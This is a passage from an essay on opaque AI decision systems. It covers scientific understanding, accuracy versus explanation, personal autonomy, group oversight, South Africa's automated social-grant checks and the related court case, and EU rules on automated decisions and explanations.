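Critics of these worries can reply that people have always used things they didn't understand. Few drivers could explain a gearbox, and doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) answer this objection for science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but that science would still have lost one of its essential aims.

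Heidari and Mohseni call this aim durable collective human understanding, a shared grasp of how and why the world works, spread across a community and passed on to new members. The community must be able to explain its claims, challenge them, and keep doing the necessary work without depending on a particular AI system, though no single scientist has to understand everything.

On this view, past losses of understanding were different because the knowledge usually passed to other people. A physicist who can't derive the results behind an instrument can ask a specialist who can. When AI takes over a task, there may be no such specialist. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the checking that would otherwise expose its mistakes.

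In 1977, Appel and Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ (the four-colour theorem). The proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. In October 2026, OpenAI released many new mathematical results from an internal model, often with proofs that software can check. When software has checked such a proof, a mathematician can be sure that the result is true without knowing why.

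This answers the comparison with gearboxes better than the one with anaesthesia or aspirin, which specialists couldn't explain either. Heidari and Mohseni accept such treatments if trials show that they work, and would record them as "verified" but not yet "understood". A trial can establish what happens if doctors give a drug, which is Pearl's intervention question, even if nobody knows the mechanism. Intellectual debt is therefore most worrying when people can't test the answers independently, or when the system or its circumstances change after the test. An update may change a credit model after it has been tested, for example, whereas aspirin stays the same drug.

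A community could also lose understanding gradually. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that if AI does a doctoral student's work in hours, institutions will train fewer students, until there are too few experts to evaluate and correct the AI. He also worries that scientists may need AI to explain the theories that AI has produced. These are predictions about institutions, so experiments on individual learners can't confirm them.

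Heidari and Mohseni propose tracking the gap between verified and understood findings as one sign of a field's dependence on AI. This measure could be misleading on its own. Suppose researchers understand 900 of a field's 1,000 verified findings. If AI adds another 1,000 in a year and researchers come to understand 300 of them, the share they understand falls from 90% to 60%, even though they understand a third more findings than before. Heidari and Mohseni also recommend that doctoral students defend their methods aloud, analyse data live and criticise unfamiliar work, which is a better test of whether a field is losing understanding.

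## Personal autonomy and the argument that accuracy is enough

Several philosophers think institutions should accept opaque AI systems the way doctors accepted aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. On their view, a bank or hospital should ask how often a system is right, but doesn't need to know why it gave a particular answer. Their critics reply that people need to know the reasons for an answer, even a correct one, to run their own lives.

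### The case for accuracy alone

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a view called computational reliabilism. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to calculate doses of chemotherapy. On this view, a doctor has good reason to believe a dose is right if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor doesn't need to know how the system calculated it. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing the system's results with known solutions and experiments, checking that the results aren't artefacts of the model, looking at the system's record in use, and asking experts.

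Reliability requires more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that faces are a poor guide to criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would give doctors a better reason to trust a system. People often explain an opaque system with a second program, such as one that highlights the parts of an image that seem to have mattered. The doctor then has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. This is a good objection to explanations that developers add afterwards, but not to models that people can follow directly, such as a simple points formula. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin recommends these interpretable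 models for high-stakes decisions.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that insisting on explanations can harm patients. As Buijsman summarises it, doctors often can't say why a treatment works, so demanding explanations from AI would be a double standard. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because people can understand it will miss some diseases and send some patients for unnecessary tests. London limits this argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes.

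Buijsman also summarizes Maya Krishnan's 2020 responses to two common reasons for demanding explanations. The first reason is that decision-makers need explanations to justify relying on a system. Krishnan replies that a reliable process is justification enough. The second is that people need explanations to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that people can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can reduce it without being able to explain the system.

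The bank example supports Krishnan's second reply. The bank gave a woman a true explanation that left out the effect of her sex, which hid the discrimination. Comparing the results of similar men and women might have revealed it. But deciding which applicants count as similar takes the same causal judgement as comparing the two job-training programmes, and an individual applicant can't see anyone else's results.

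The combined argument goes like this:

1. A way of making decisions is justified if it leads to the right decision often enough.
2. Tests can show how often a system is right, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. Some opaque systems are right more often than any alternative that people can explain.
4. Institutions may therefore use these systems for serious decisions without being able to explain the answers.

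Buijsman supplies the first premise, which he thinks these philosophers assume without stating. He compares it to John Rawls's view that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Durán and Jongsma would not accept the whole argument, because they think reliability justifies believing a result but not necessarily acting on it. If a system correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, doctors may still disagree about whether to give antibiotics immediately or wait for symptoms to avoid side effects, and accuracy alone can't settle that disagreement.

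A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a medical system works outside its original setting. It is unclear how often an opaque system is the most accurate option. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Where a points formula is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque system.

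### When a correct decision comes without reasons

Vaassen argues that an opaque system can harm people even if it is accurate and fair. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for every government job better than any human panel could. Rejected applicants can ask for a second assessment, but nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job therefore can't tell whether to take another maths course, study abroad or keep her role in the student union. Vaassen thinks this undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

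Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 argument for a right to explanation starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy. According to Buijsman, she thinks people need to understand the rules so they can plan, and need reasons afterwards so they can challenge mistakes and unfairness.

Suppose a bank replaces a published points formula that classifies 80% of applicants correctly with an opaque system that classifies 90% correctly. The new system refuses a loan to a woman who would have defaulted. If only accuracy matters, the bank has done nothing wrong, and it may have saved her from a debt she couldn't repay. But under the old formula she could have learned that paying off her credit card would get her the loan next year. Now she doesn't know whether to pay off the card, stay in her job or give up on the loan. She also can't tell whether the bank refused her because of her finances or because it mixed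 up her file with someone else's.

Supporters of the new system can reply that getting a loan also gives people control over their lives. Among 1,000 applicants, the old formula makes 200 mistakes and the new system makes 100. If half the mistakes in each case are refusals of people who would have repaid, 50 more of these people get loans under the new system. Most of them would probably prefer the loan to a good explanation for being refused.

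However, applicants may not benefit from the gain in accuracy. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), points out that a bank may design a system to avoid bad loans even if this excludes some low-risk borrowers. The new system would still be 90% accurate if it made 10 bad loans and wrongly refused 90 of the 1,000 applicants. Only 10 additional creditworthy applicants would then get loans, and all 1,000 would have lost the published formula.

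The bank does seem to wrong the woman by withholding an explanation she could have used, even though the refusal was correct. But a large enough gain in accuracy for applicants could outweigh that wrong. It also matters whether people could act on the reasons. London's argument is strongest in medicine, where a patient can't earn a better dose of chemotherapy, and Vaassen's is strongest in decisions people can prepare for, such as those about jobs, loans and education.

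Durán and Jongsma think patients can keep their autonomy even if nobody can explain the system. A patient needs to know the possible treatments and the risks and side effects of each, and to choose one. The doctor has to be able to explain the treatments, but not the algorithm. This works because the patient makes the final choice, whereas a loan applicant doesn't choose whether the bank lends her money.

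### How much applicants need to know

Vaassen argues that applicants need to know which changes would reliably affect the decision, but doesn't ask institutions to reveal everything about a system. Applicants would benefit from knowing that the system almost never accepts people without a degree, but not from knowing that a certain kind of username slightly helps one small group of them. Researchers can often discover which changes matter by varying the inputs and observing the outputs.

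Explanation tools often report the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, but Vaassen, drawing on Rudin, notes that what counts as small depends on a person's circumstances. One borrower might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move house, while another might find moving easier. Vaassen therefore thinks people should get a range of realistic options rather than just one.

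He also accepts that revealing the criteria has drawbacks. It may help those who can already afford to meet them, for example if a system favours graduates of expensive universities. It may also make the criteria less useful. If students learn that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club, many will join just to get a job, and membership will be a weaker sign of how well someone can argue.

This second drawback is greatest when a system relies on signs of success instead of its causes. If a bank's system favours people who rent penthouses, applicants who find out can rent one without becoming any more likely to repay a loan. But paying off debts probably makes someone a safer borrower, so the bank risks less by revealing that criterion. An institution that doesn't know which of its criteria are causes can't tell which it can safely publish.

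Institutions can also publish a system's goal, accuracy and known biases without explaining individual decisions. Buijsman himself has proposed this kind of transparency, but says it mainly helps people object to the system as a whole. The refused borrower would learn that the system is wrong about one applicant in ten, but not whether she is one of them.

Susienka thinks some decisions made by a machine would wrong people even if the machine explained them perfectly. She focuses on relationships with special duties, such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants. She argues that in serious cases a person should make the decision, take responsibility for it and recognise what it means for the other person's life. An AI system can't do this, so she supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

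This seems more convincing for a prison sentence than for a car loan, where many applicants would be glad not to meet a loan officer. Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them. But human experts generalise from past cases too, and a tired official can give someone very little recognition. A right to a human decision would provide the recognition she wants only if the human had time to consider the case.

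### Accuracy when people make the final decision

Buijsman argues that requiring explanations can be right even if only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions. Mistakes are also harder to correct when the system doesn't give its reasons.

It is less clear that explanations would solve these problems. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions. He blames the methods, since people who saw these explanations didn't get better at predicting what the system would do, and so didn't really understand it. He may be right, but then his case for explanations depends partly on better ones that developers have yet to produce.

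Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results after accounting for problems with human reliance and uncorrected mistakes, concern for outcomes gives no reason to choose a less accurate process that people can explain instead. Arguments about autonomy would still apply.

He therefore proposes using AI in ways that still let people explain the final decision. One system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has the condition. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system independently read scans that two radiologists would usually read. Patients went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This saved work and detected more cancers.

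Buijsman's third example is a health insurer that uses AI to score claims. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it, and Buijsman argues that nobody needs to mention the AI in those reasons.

On Vaassen's definition of a causal explanation, however, the score is part of the reason for the rejection, because the insurer would have paid the claim unread if the score had been higher. The employee can explain why the claim failed the insurer's standards, but not why it had to meet them when the insurer may have paid similar claims unread. Someone planning a future claim may need to know only the standards, since a claim that meets them should succeed whether or not an employee reads it. Someone who complains of unequal treatment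 would also need to know about the score.

Keeping the AI out of the harder cases can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a bank copied the insurer, automatically approving 500 of 1,000 loan applicants and leaving the other 500 to staff. If staff would decide about 75% of those cases correctly and the system about 85%, using staff would mean 50 more wrong decisions, though every refused applicant would get a reason. Given Buijsman's concession, only autonomy could then justify accepting the extra mistakes, unless appeals corrected enough of them.

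### Autonomy in forming one's own judgments

The refused borrower wants some control over a decision that someone else makes about her. A loan officer who uses the system faces a different problem, which is whether his judgments are still his own. Solving one problem may not solve the other, because he could give her a full set of reasons that he had copied from a chatbot without thinking about them.

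*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines how AI affects the autonomy of people who use it to make decisions. Buijsman and his coauthors think autonomy requires both competence (the ability to make informed judgments) and authenticity (acting on values that are really one's own). People can lose competence or authenticity in one area of life and keep it in others.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI threatens competence partly because it gives too little warning of failure. A radiologist can see when a patient isn't holding their breath during an MRI scan, and knows that the image will be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give such signals, so users don't know when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues also worry about lost skills, although they accept that some losses don't matter much, such as being worse at mental arithmetic because of calculators.

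AI may threaten authenticity by changing people's values without their noticing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people used a writing assistant biased for or against social media to write about whether social media was good for society. Their posts tended to reflect the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

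This is good evidence that AI can influence an opinion unnoticed, but an opinion about social media isn't one of most people's deepest values. Buijsman and colleagues predict that such shifts will persist and accumulate over repeated use, which a single session can't show. They also suggest that a change in values is authentic only if the person could become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are, which may be too strict. People pick up values from parents, friends and newspapers without noticing, so a critic could say that hardly anyone's values would pass this test. One possible reply is that a single company's chatbot can push millions of people in the same direction, whereas friends and newspapers disagree with each other.

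Buijsman and colleagues recommend several changes to how people work with AI. A system could warn users when a case is very different from those in its training data, or when there is information it hasn't considered. For example, NarxCare, which predicts whether patients might be addicted to opioids, can count painkillers that someone bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to doubt the prediction. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences, so better warnings won't help much unless doctors can safely disagree with it.

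They also recommend regular practice without AI, giving people tasks of their own instead of having them correct the AI, and adding interface steps that prompt users to reflect on their values. They acknowledge there is little evidence so far on whether the warnings, the practice or the reflection would work.

They also suggest that AI should adapt to each user's values, particularly because many models reflect Western ones. That would reduce the pressure on users to adopt the model's values, but it could also shield them from good objections to their own. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a strong argument hasn't necessarily become less authentic.

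### AI that asks questions

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes AI that helps people reach their own conclusions. He thinks that as life becomes more complicated, people may be unable to cope with all their decisions without AI, but that if AI frames their options, other people's priorities may come to direct their lives. He is especially critical of nudges, which steer people without removing any options. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is one example. If AI gave each person a different nudge, the public would find it hard to notice and debate what was happening.

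Koralus takes a good philosophy tutor as his model. The tutor makes sure a student considers the main questions about a topic, but leaves the student to answer them. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon and correctly concludes from it that it is noon. Most people decide that this person doesn't know the time, and so give up the definition. Koralus argues that the new view is their own even though someone else asked the question, because they changed their minds by their own standards.

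He calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a judgment would survive any relevant question someone might raise. People don't have to consider every question in advance, which would be impossible. For example, someone in a hurry plans to order fish from a restaurant but sees a banner showing the most popular dish and orders that instead. If they would go back to the fish after thinking about what they wanted from the meal, the banner has moved them away from equilibrium.

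An assistant built this way wouldn't tell a would-be borrower whether to take out a loan. It might ask how she would make the payments if her working hours fell, or whether she could buy something cheaper. Answering these questions would give her practice in causal reasoning, which an answer-only system would not.

But whoever chooses the questions can influence the answer. A lender's assistant could ask a borrower what she would do with the money and how she would feel about missing this chance, and never mention her working hours. Koralus recognises this danger and says that a sophist can superficially resemble a philosopher. He responds that the system must itself seek the truth, and that users should own and control it and be able to choose among competing systems. Yet a borrower would find it hard to tell whether an assistant was seeking the truth, because she wouldn't know which questions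 it had left out.

Koralus also admits that nobody can say definitively which questions are relevant. He suggests relying on communities of truth-seekers, who often agree on what people should consider even when they disagree about conclusions. This may work for philosophers or scientists, but borrowers and lenders have conflicting interests. Answering questions also takes time. His dilemma began with people who had too many decisions to make, and someone in that position may just want to know which loan is cheapest.

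Koralus offers little evidence that such a system would work. He cites as an early sign a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But that chatbot was trying to talk people out of a particular belief, which is closer to rhetoric than to tutoring. A better test would have some people make a decision with a questioning assistant and others make it after receiving a recommendation, then show both groups important questions from an independent source. If the first group changed their minds more often, the questioning assistant would have failed by Koralus's own standard.

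## How groups and public bodies keep watch over decisions made with AI

A refused borrower sees only the decision about her own loan, while the bank sees thousands of decisions and is the only one that can change the AI system behind them. Public bodies are in the same position, except that people can't take a welfare claim to another provider.

Oversight takes four steps: noticing a possible error, asking for reasons, correcting the case and changing the system. In a hypothetical example, a welfare office refuses a man's claim because an old record lists him as working at a factory that has closed, but the office's system shows only "refused".

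The official who sends the letter can't tell that this refusal is wrong, because it looks like all the correct ones. If the screen had shown "refused: employed at the Mill Road factory", anyone who knew the factory had closed would have questioned it. The man knows he has no job, but he may assume he has misunderstood the rules. If he asks for reasons, the official can only guess. The man then has to guess what to disprove to get his case corrected, and he might send his bank statements but leave out his dismissal letter. If three hundred of his former colleagues have the same problem, their complaints to the office will appear unrelated.

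An office can partly check an AI system's decisions even when the system gives no reasons. An official can decide a case again from scratch, and a manager can investigate a random sample of refusals to estimate how many are wrong. But both take much more work than reading a reason, and the sample may not show what caused the errors.

Each step of the appeals process also misses some mistakes. If 300 of 1,000 wrongly refused people complain, half of them find out what they need to disprove, and half of those win, the office corrects 75 mistakes. A manager who judges the system by successful appeals will underestimate its mistakes by a factor of about 13.

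### When everyone follows the same system

Groups have another way to notice errors, which is that their members disagree. They can lose it if everyone relies on the same AI.

Take an invented committee of eleven that settles yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each member is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least six are right is

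P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(11 − k), for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.85

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of eleven. If all eleven follow one AI system instead, the committee is right exactly as often as the system. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions.

| How members decide | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions with a 6–5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 149 | 99 |
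| All follow an 80% accurate system | 200 | 0 |
| All follow a 90% accurate system | 100 | 0 |

The independent committee can tell from close votes which of its decisions are more likely to be wrong. It would split 6–5 on about 282 questions, which include two-thirds of its mistakes. If it reconsidered those questions and got more than about 82% of them right, it would make fewer mistakes overall than the 90% accurate system. A committee that follows the system always votes 11–0, so its votes give no sign of which decisions might be wrong.

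The committee could keep both advantages by voting first and then comparing its answer with that of the 90% accurate system. If the committee's mistakes are also independent of the system's, the two would disagree on 219 of the 1,000 questions and both be wrong on only 15. Members would still have to work out which was right in those 219 cases, and usually it would be the system.

Disagreement can also remain if only some members use the AI. If six of eleven members follow the system, its answer wins every vote. But when an 80% accurate system is wrong, an average of 3.25 of the other five members vote against it, compared with 1.75 when it is right. A chair who looked only at the result would miss this difference.

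Real committees are less independent than this one. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes the wisdom of crowds as the result of combining independent judgments, but committee members read the same briefing and listen to the same chair. If they all copied one colleague on 30% of questions, the majority would be right about 79% of the time instead of 85%. Majority voting also lowers accuracy when most people share a misconception. If each member is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 37% of the time. The choice between the two job-training programmes may be that kind of question, since few students understood the pattern behind it.

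Discussion makes members less independent, but it can still help. One councillor who knows that programme B recruits experienced people can change ten other minds, but only if she has looked at something other than the AI's answer and the others ask why she disagrees.

### What groups do with AI and explanations

Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's answers more alike. In a 2023 experiment with management consultants, people who used GPT-4 had better product ideas on average, but their ideas were 41% less diverse than those of people without it. That figure measures variety, not mistakes, so it doesn't show that groups using AI miss more errors.

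Explanations may help groups with the last step of oversight, deciding whether to change a system or use it at all. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, asked 43 people whether a public employment agency should use a system that scores jobseekers' chances of finding work. A private company had built the system for Austria's employment agency, which put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections. Participants could choose from 36 short explanations of the system's data, workings, context and intended use by staff. Twelve people worked alone, and the rest worked in eight groups of three to five.

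The groups used the explanations to reach a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the system. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks, but missed hearing other views. Because everyone had the explanations, the study can't show how much they helped. It also compared few people. Still, the result suggests that a council could sensibly have members read the explanations alone before discussing them.

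Schmude and colleagues also cite earlier research on AI-assisted decisions, which found that groups understood a system about as well as individuals did. In that research, groups had more productive discussions when they got arguments both for and against the AI's recommendation.

The Austrian agency would have let its counsellors override a jobseeker's score, but only if they gave a reason. Such a rule creates a useful record of disagreements. It also makes accepting a score less work than rejecting it, so busy counsellors may accept scores more readily.

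Public bodies can also use AI to learn what the public thinks. On platforms such as Polis, people write statements and vote on each other's, and software picks out those that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Newer methods use language models to write a joint statement and predict how each participant would rate it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that there is no single collective will for such methods to find, because the result always depends partly on the method. Revel and Pénigaud think governments should treat these summaries as a guide and not as a binding decision, and they warn of collective over-reliance, in which people mistake the output for the public's verdict.

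A council that learns only that "residents support programme B" can't tell which objections the summary left out, or whether another method would have favoured A. One remedy is to use AI to make disagreements, trade-offs and the path to a decision more visible. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a handbook chapter that proposes this.

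### South Africa's automated grant checks

A court case in South Africa shows how oversight can fail even after officials have noticed a problem. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for people aged 18 to 59 who couldn't support themselves. It now pays about 8 million people R370 (about US$23) each a month (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

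People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs two automated checks. One searches government databases, including tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records, for signs of income. The other uses information from the applicant's bank to see whether more than R624 came into the account that month. If the two conflict, the bank check prevails.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. Judge Twala (2025), of the High Court in Pretoria, ruled that both checks were unlawful. He calls them automated but never AI, and a limit of R624 is easy to understand. The case is therefore better evidence about answers without adequate reasons than about systems too complicated to explain.

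The bank check uses deposits as a sign of income, and it counts every deposit, whatever it was for. In a hypothetical case, a woman's sister sends her R1,000 to buy school uniforms for the sister's children. The money isn't income, but it puts her over the limit, so she loses the grant for that month.

SASSA knew about such problems. Twala notes that SASSA called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports, and that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. He found it incomprehensible that the government kept using data it knew was inaccurate.

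Nobody seems to know how many people the checks wrongly exclude. The challengers cited a 2021 report suggesting that outdated unemployment data led to the rejection of 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. That estimate is inferred from the age of the data and how often people change jobs. The challengers' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, later told the appeal court that the figure could be as high as 33%, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). SASSA could estimate the share of refusals that are mistaken more reliably, to within about three percentage points, by investigating a random sample of 1,000 by hand.

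Declined applicants do get a partial reason. The Citizen's *Sassa explains why some Covid-19 SRD grant applications are declined* says that one such reason, "alternative income source identified", means that more money than the limit came into the person's account. This would tell the woman which check she had failed but not which deposit had counted against her. A 58-year-old named Mtshali told the news site Context that dealing with an automatic message was "like shouting into an empty room and only hearing your echo".

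The government's lawyer told the appeal court that applicants who are refused learn the reasons and can then correct their records. The Global Center on AI Governance, an outside organisation that the court allowed to argue in the case, replied that such decisions require "individualised, intelligible reasons". The two disagree about how much detail counts as a reason, so both could be right about the facts.

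Even a detailed reason would have done little to help the woman, because the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. She couldn't have shown her sister's message about the uniforms to the independent tribunal that decides appeals. The social development minister appoints the tribunal's members. In the case before Twala, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The Institute for Economic Justice (2024) complained that an appeal repeated the same flawed check that the applicant was appealing against.

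Brickhill said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". It might be one, but appeals would fail at the same rate if nearly all the original refusals were correct. Repeating a check on the same data gives the same answer, right or wrong, so the failure rate is poor evidence either way.

Twala struck down the two checks and the ban on new evidence, allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices, and limited "income" to money received regularly from work, business or investments. But the government appealed, which suspended the ruling. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that SASSA has contracted six banks to run means tests until July 2027, for this grant and others. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and, as Damons reports, had not ruled three months later.

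Twala concluded that the government used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The National Treasury denies this and says the checks prevent fraud and payments to people who don't qualify. If Twala is right, better explanations alone wouldn't have fixed the system, because the people with the power to change it benefited from its errors.

### What the grant figures can and can't show

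The automated checks may not account for all of the steep fall in the number of grant recipients. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), Mark Gaffley, who works for the Global Center on AI Governance, attributes the fall to the digital application process. Twala attributes it to stricter eligibility criteria. New rules in April 2022 both cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and made electronic applications compulsory, so comparing recipient numbers before and after can't separate the two causes.

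Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April because there were fewer applications. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and SASSA approved 69% of them in both months. The lower limit may have kept some people from applying, and others may have been unable to apply online.

A later gap between the number of people who qualified and the number approved has a similar explanation. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify. In March 2023, 14 million applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million, leaving a gap of 10 million. Even if every refusal was wrong, refusals would account for only 5.7 million of that gap. At least 4.3 million others never applied. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, likewise estimate that about half the target population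 is excluded, though they work for the institute that brought the case.

People who never apply for a benefit receive no refusal to question or appeal. A public body that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will miss these people, however well it explains its decisions. To find them, it has to compare its list of recipients with an independent estimate of who should be on it.

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

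GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government told the appeal court that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system. This is a strong argument against having officials check everyone, which would take about 7,800 full-time staff at five minutes per person. Reviewing the million monthly appeals at the same speed would take about 520. If officials needed half an hour per appeal to look through bank records and ask about deposits, they would need about 3,100 staff, which is expensive but not obviously impossible.

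Spatola argues that efficiency can weaken accountability even when a person reviews every answer. Policymakers tend to ask whether an agency has disclosed its system and whether someone can step in before a decision is final. He thinks they should also ask whether that person is likely to step in. An official who has to close a hundred cases by the evening may be allowed to overrule the system but have no realistic chance to do so.

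In his experiments on expert advice, Spatola found that human experts influenced people more than algorithms did. But both kinds of advice changed how people evaluated their own decisions, so a reviewer who has seen the system's answer is no longer an independent check on it. He also cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who consider the legal distinction between automated and human decisions too simple, because officials may rely heavily on the system in decisions that are formally their own.

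Spatola's argument is plausible, but he applies experimental findings to government offices without measuring how officials there behave. He recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and that they keep monitoring over-reliance while the system is in use. An agency could do this by adding made-up cases with known answers to its reviewers' work. If a team approved 120 of 200 wrong refusals, its over-reliance rate would be about 60%, give or take seven points. To test whether reasons help officials catch mistakes, the agency could also show some reviewers only "alternative income source identified" and show others the deposits themselves.

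Such a test costs little compared with paying the staff. An outside body needs to insist on it, perhaps because the results could embarrass the agency.

### Accurate decisions and legitimate power

Even a system that made no mistakes could leave a complaint unanswered. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that besides getting good results, people who govern through AI must follow proper procedures and have the authority to use that power, and the public must be able to tell that they do. He says governments owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person they refuse.

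The woman with the R1,000 deposit needs to know which payment counted against her, while the public needs to know who decided that deposits count as income, and why. The court case revealed much more about that decision than a letter to an applicant would. For example, Twala found that the finance minister had no power to dictate rules to the social development minister in order to reduce the number of recipients. That objection would hold even if the bank check were perfectly accurate.

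A critic could reply that getting the money matters more to hungry people than whether the right minister wrote the rules. If a legitimate process paid fewer eligible people than an illegitimate one, many applicants would reasonably prefer the illegitimate one. Lazar's argument gives a government a reason to fix its procedures, but it doesn't show that procedures should always come before results.

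In this case, however, nobody can fully measure the results without first settling the policy question of whether a gift from a relative counts as income. The government counted it, and Twala did not. Under the government's definition, the check was right to exclude the woman whose sister sent her R1,000, but under Twala's it made a mistake.

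## Legal duties to give reasons and to keep people in charge

When software makes an important decision about someone in Europe, the law often entitles that person to learn how it did so and to put their case to a human. In the European Union, these rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers any automated use of personal data, so it would apply even to a rule as simple as South Africa's income limit for grants. The EU's newer AI Act covers only AI, and its duties on human oversight don't apply yet. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part about automated decisions.

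People have the strongest rights when a machine decides alone. Much of the legal argument is about what happens when a person signs the machine's decision.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Examples include automatically refusing someone a social benefit or an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If a law authorises the decision, as it usually would for a state benefit, that law must provide the safeguards.

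Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Some scholars cited in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) inferred a right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

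Under guidelines that data protection authorities issued in 2017, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign every refusal, because human involvement must be more than a token review. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency that calculates the score may therefore owe the applicant an explanation, even if a bank employee sends the refusal.

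### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice decided what such an explanation must contain in a case about an Austrian phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that she had reason to suspect a mistake because her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it neither gave her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

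On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. According to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it "actually applied" so that people can tell which of their data it used and how. The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. Sending someone the algorithm isn't enough, and neither is describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

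If the agency had told CK only that her credit standing was insufficient, it would have given her no reasons. A formula with two hundred weights would also have been inadequate, because she couldn't have followed it. In an adequate letter, the agency might have listed the data it used, explained that an unpaid invoice from 2021 had lowered her score the most, and added that she would have passed without it. If she had in fact paid that invoice, she would have known what to dispute.

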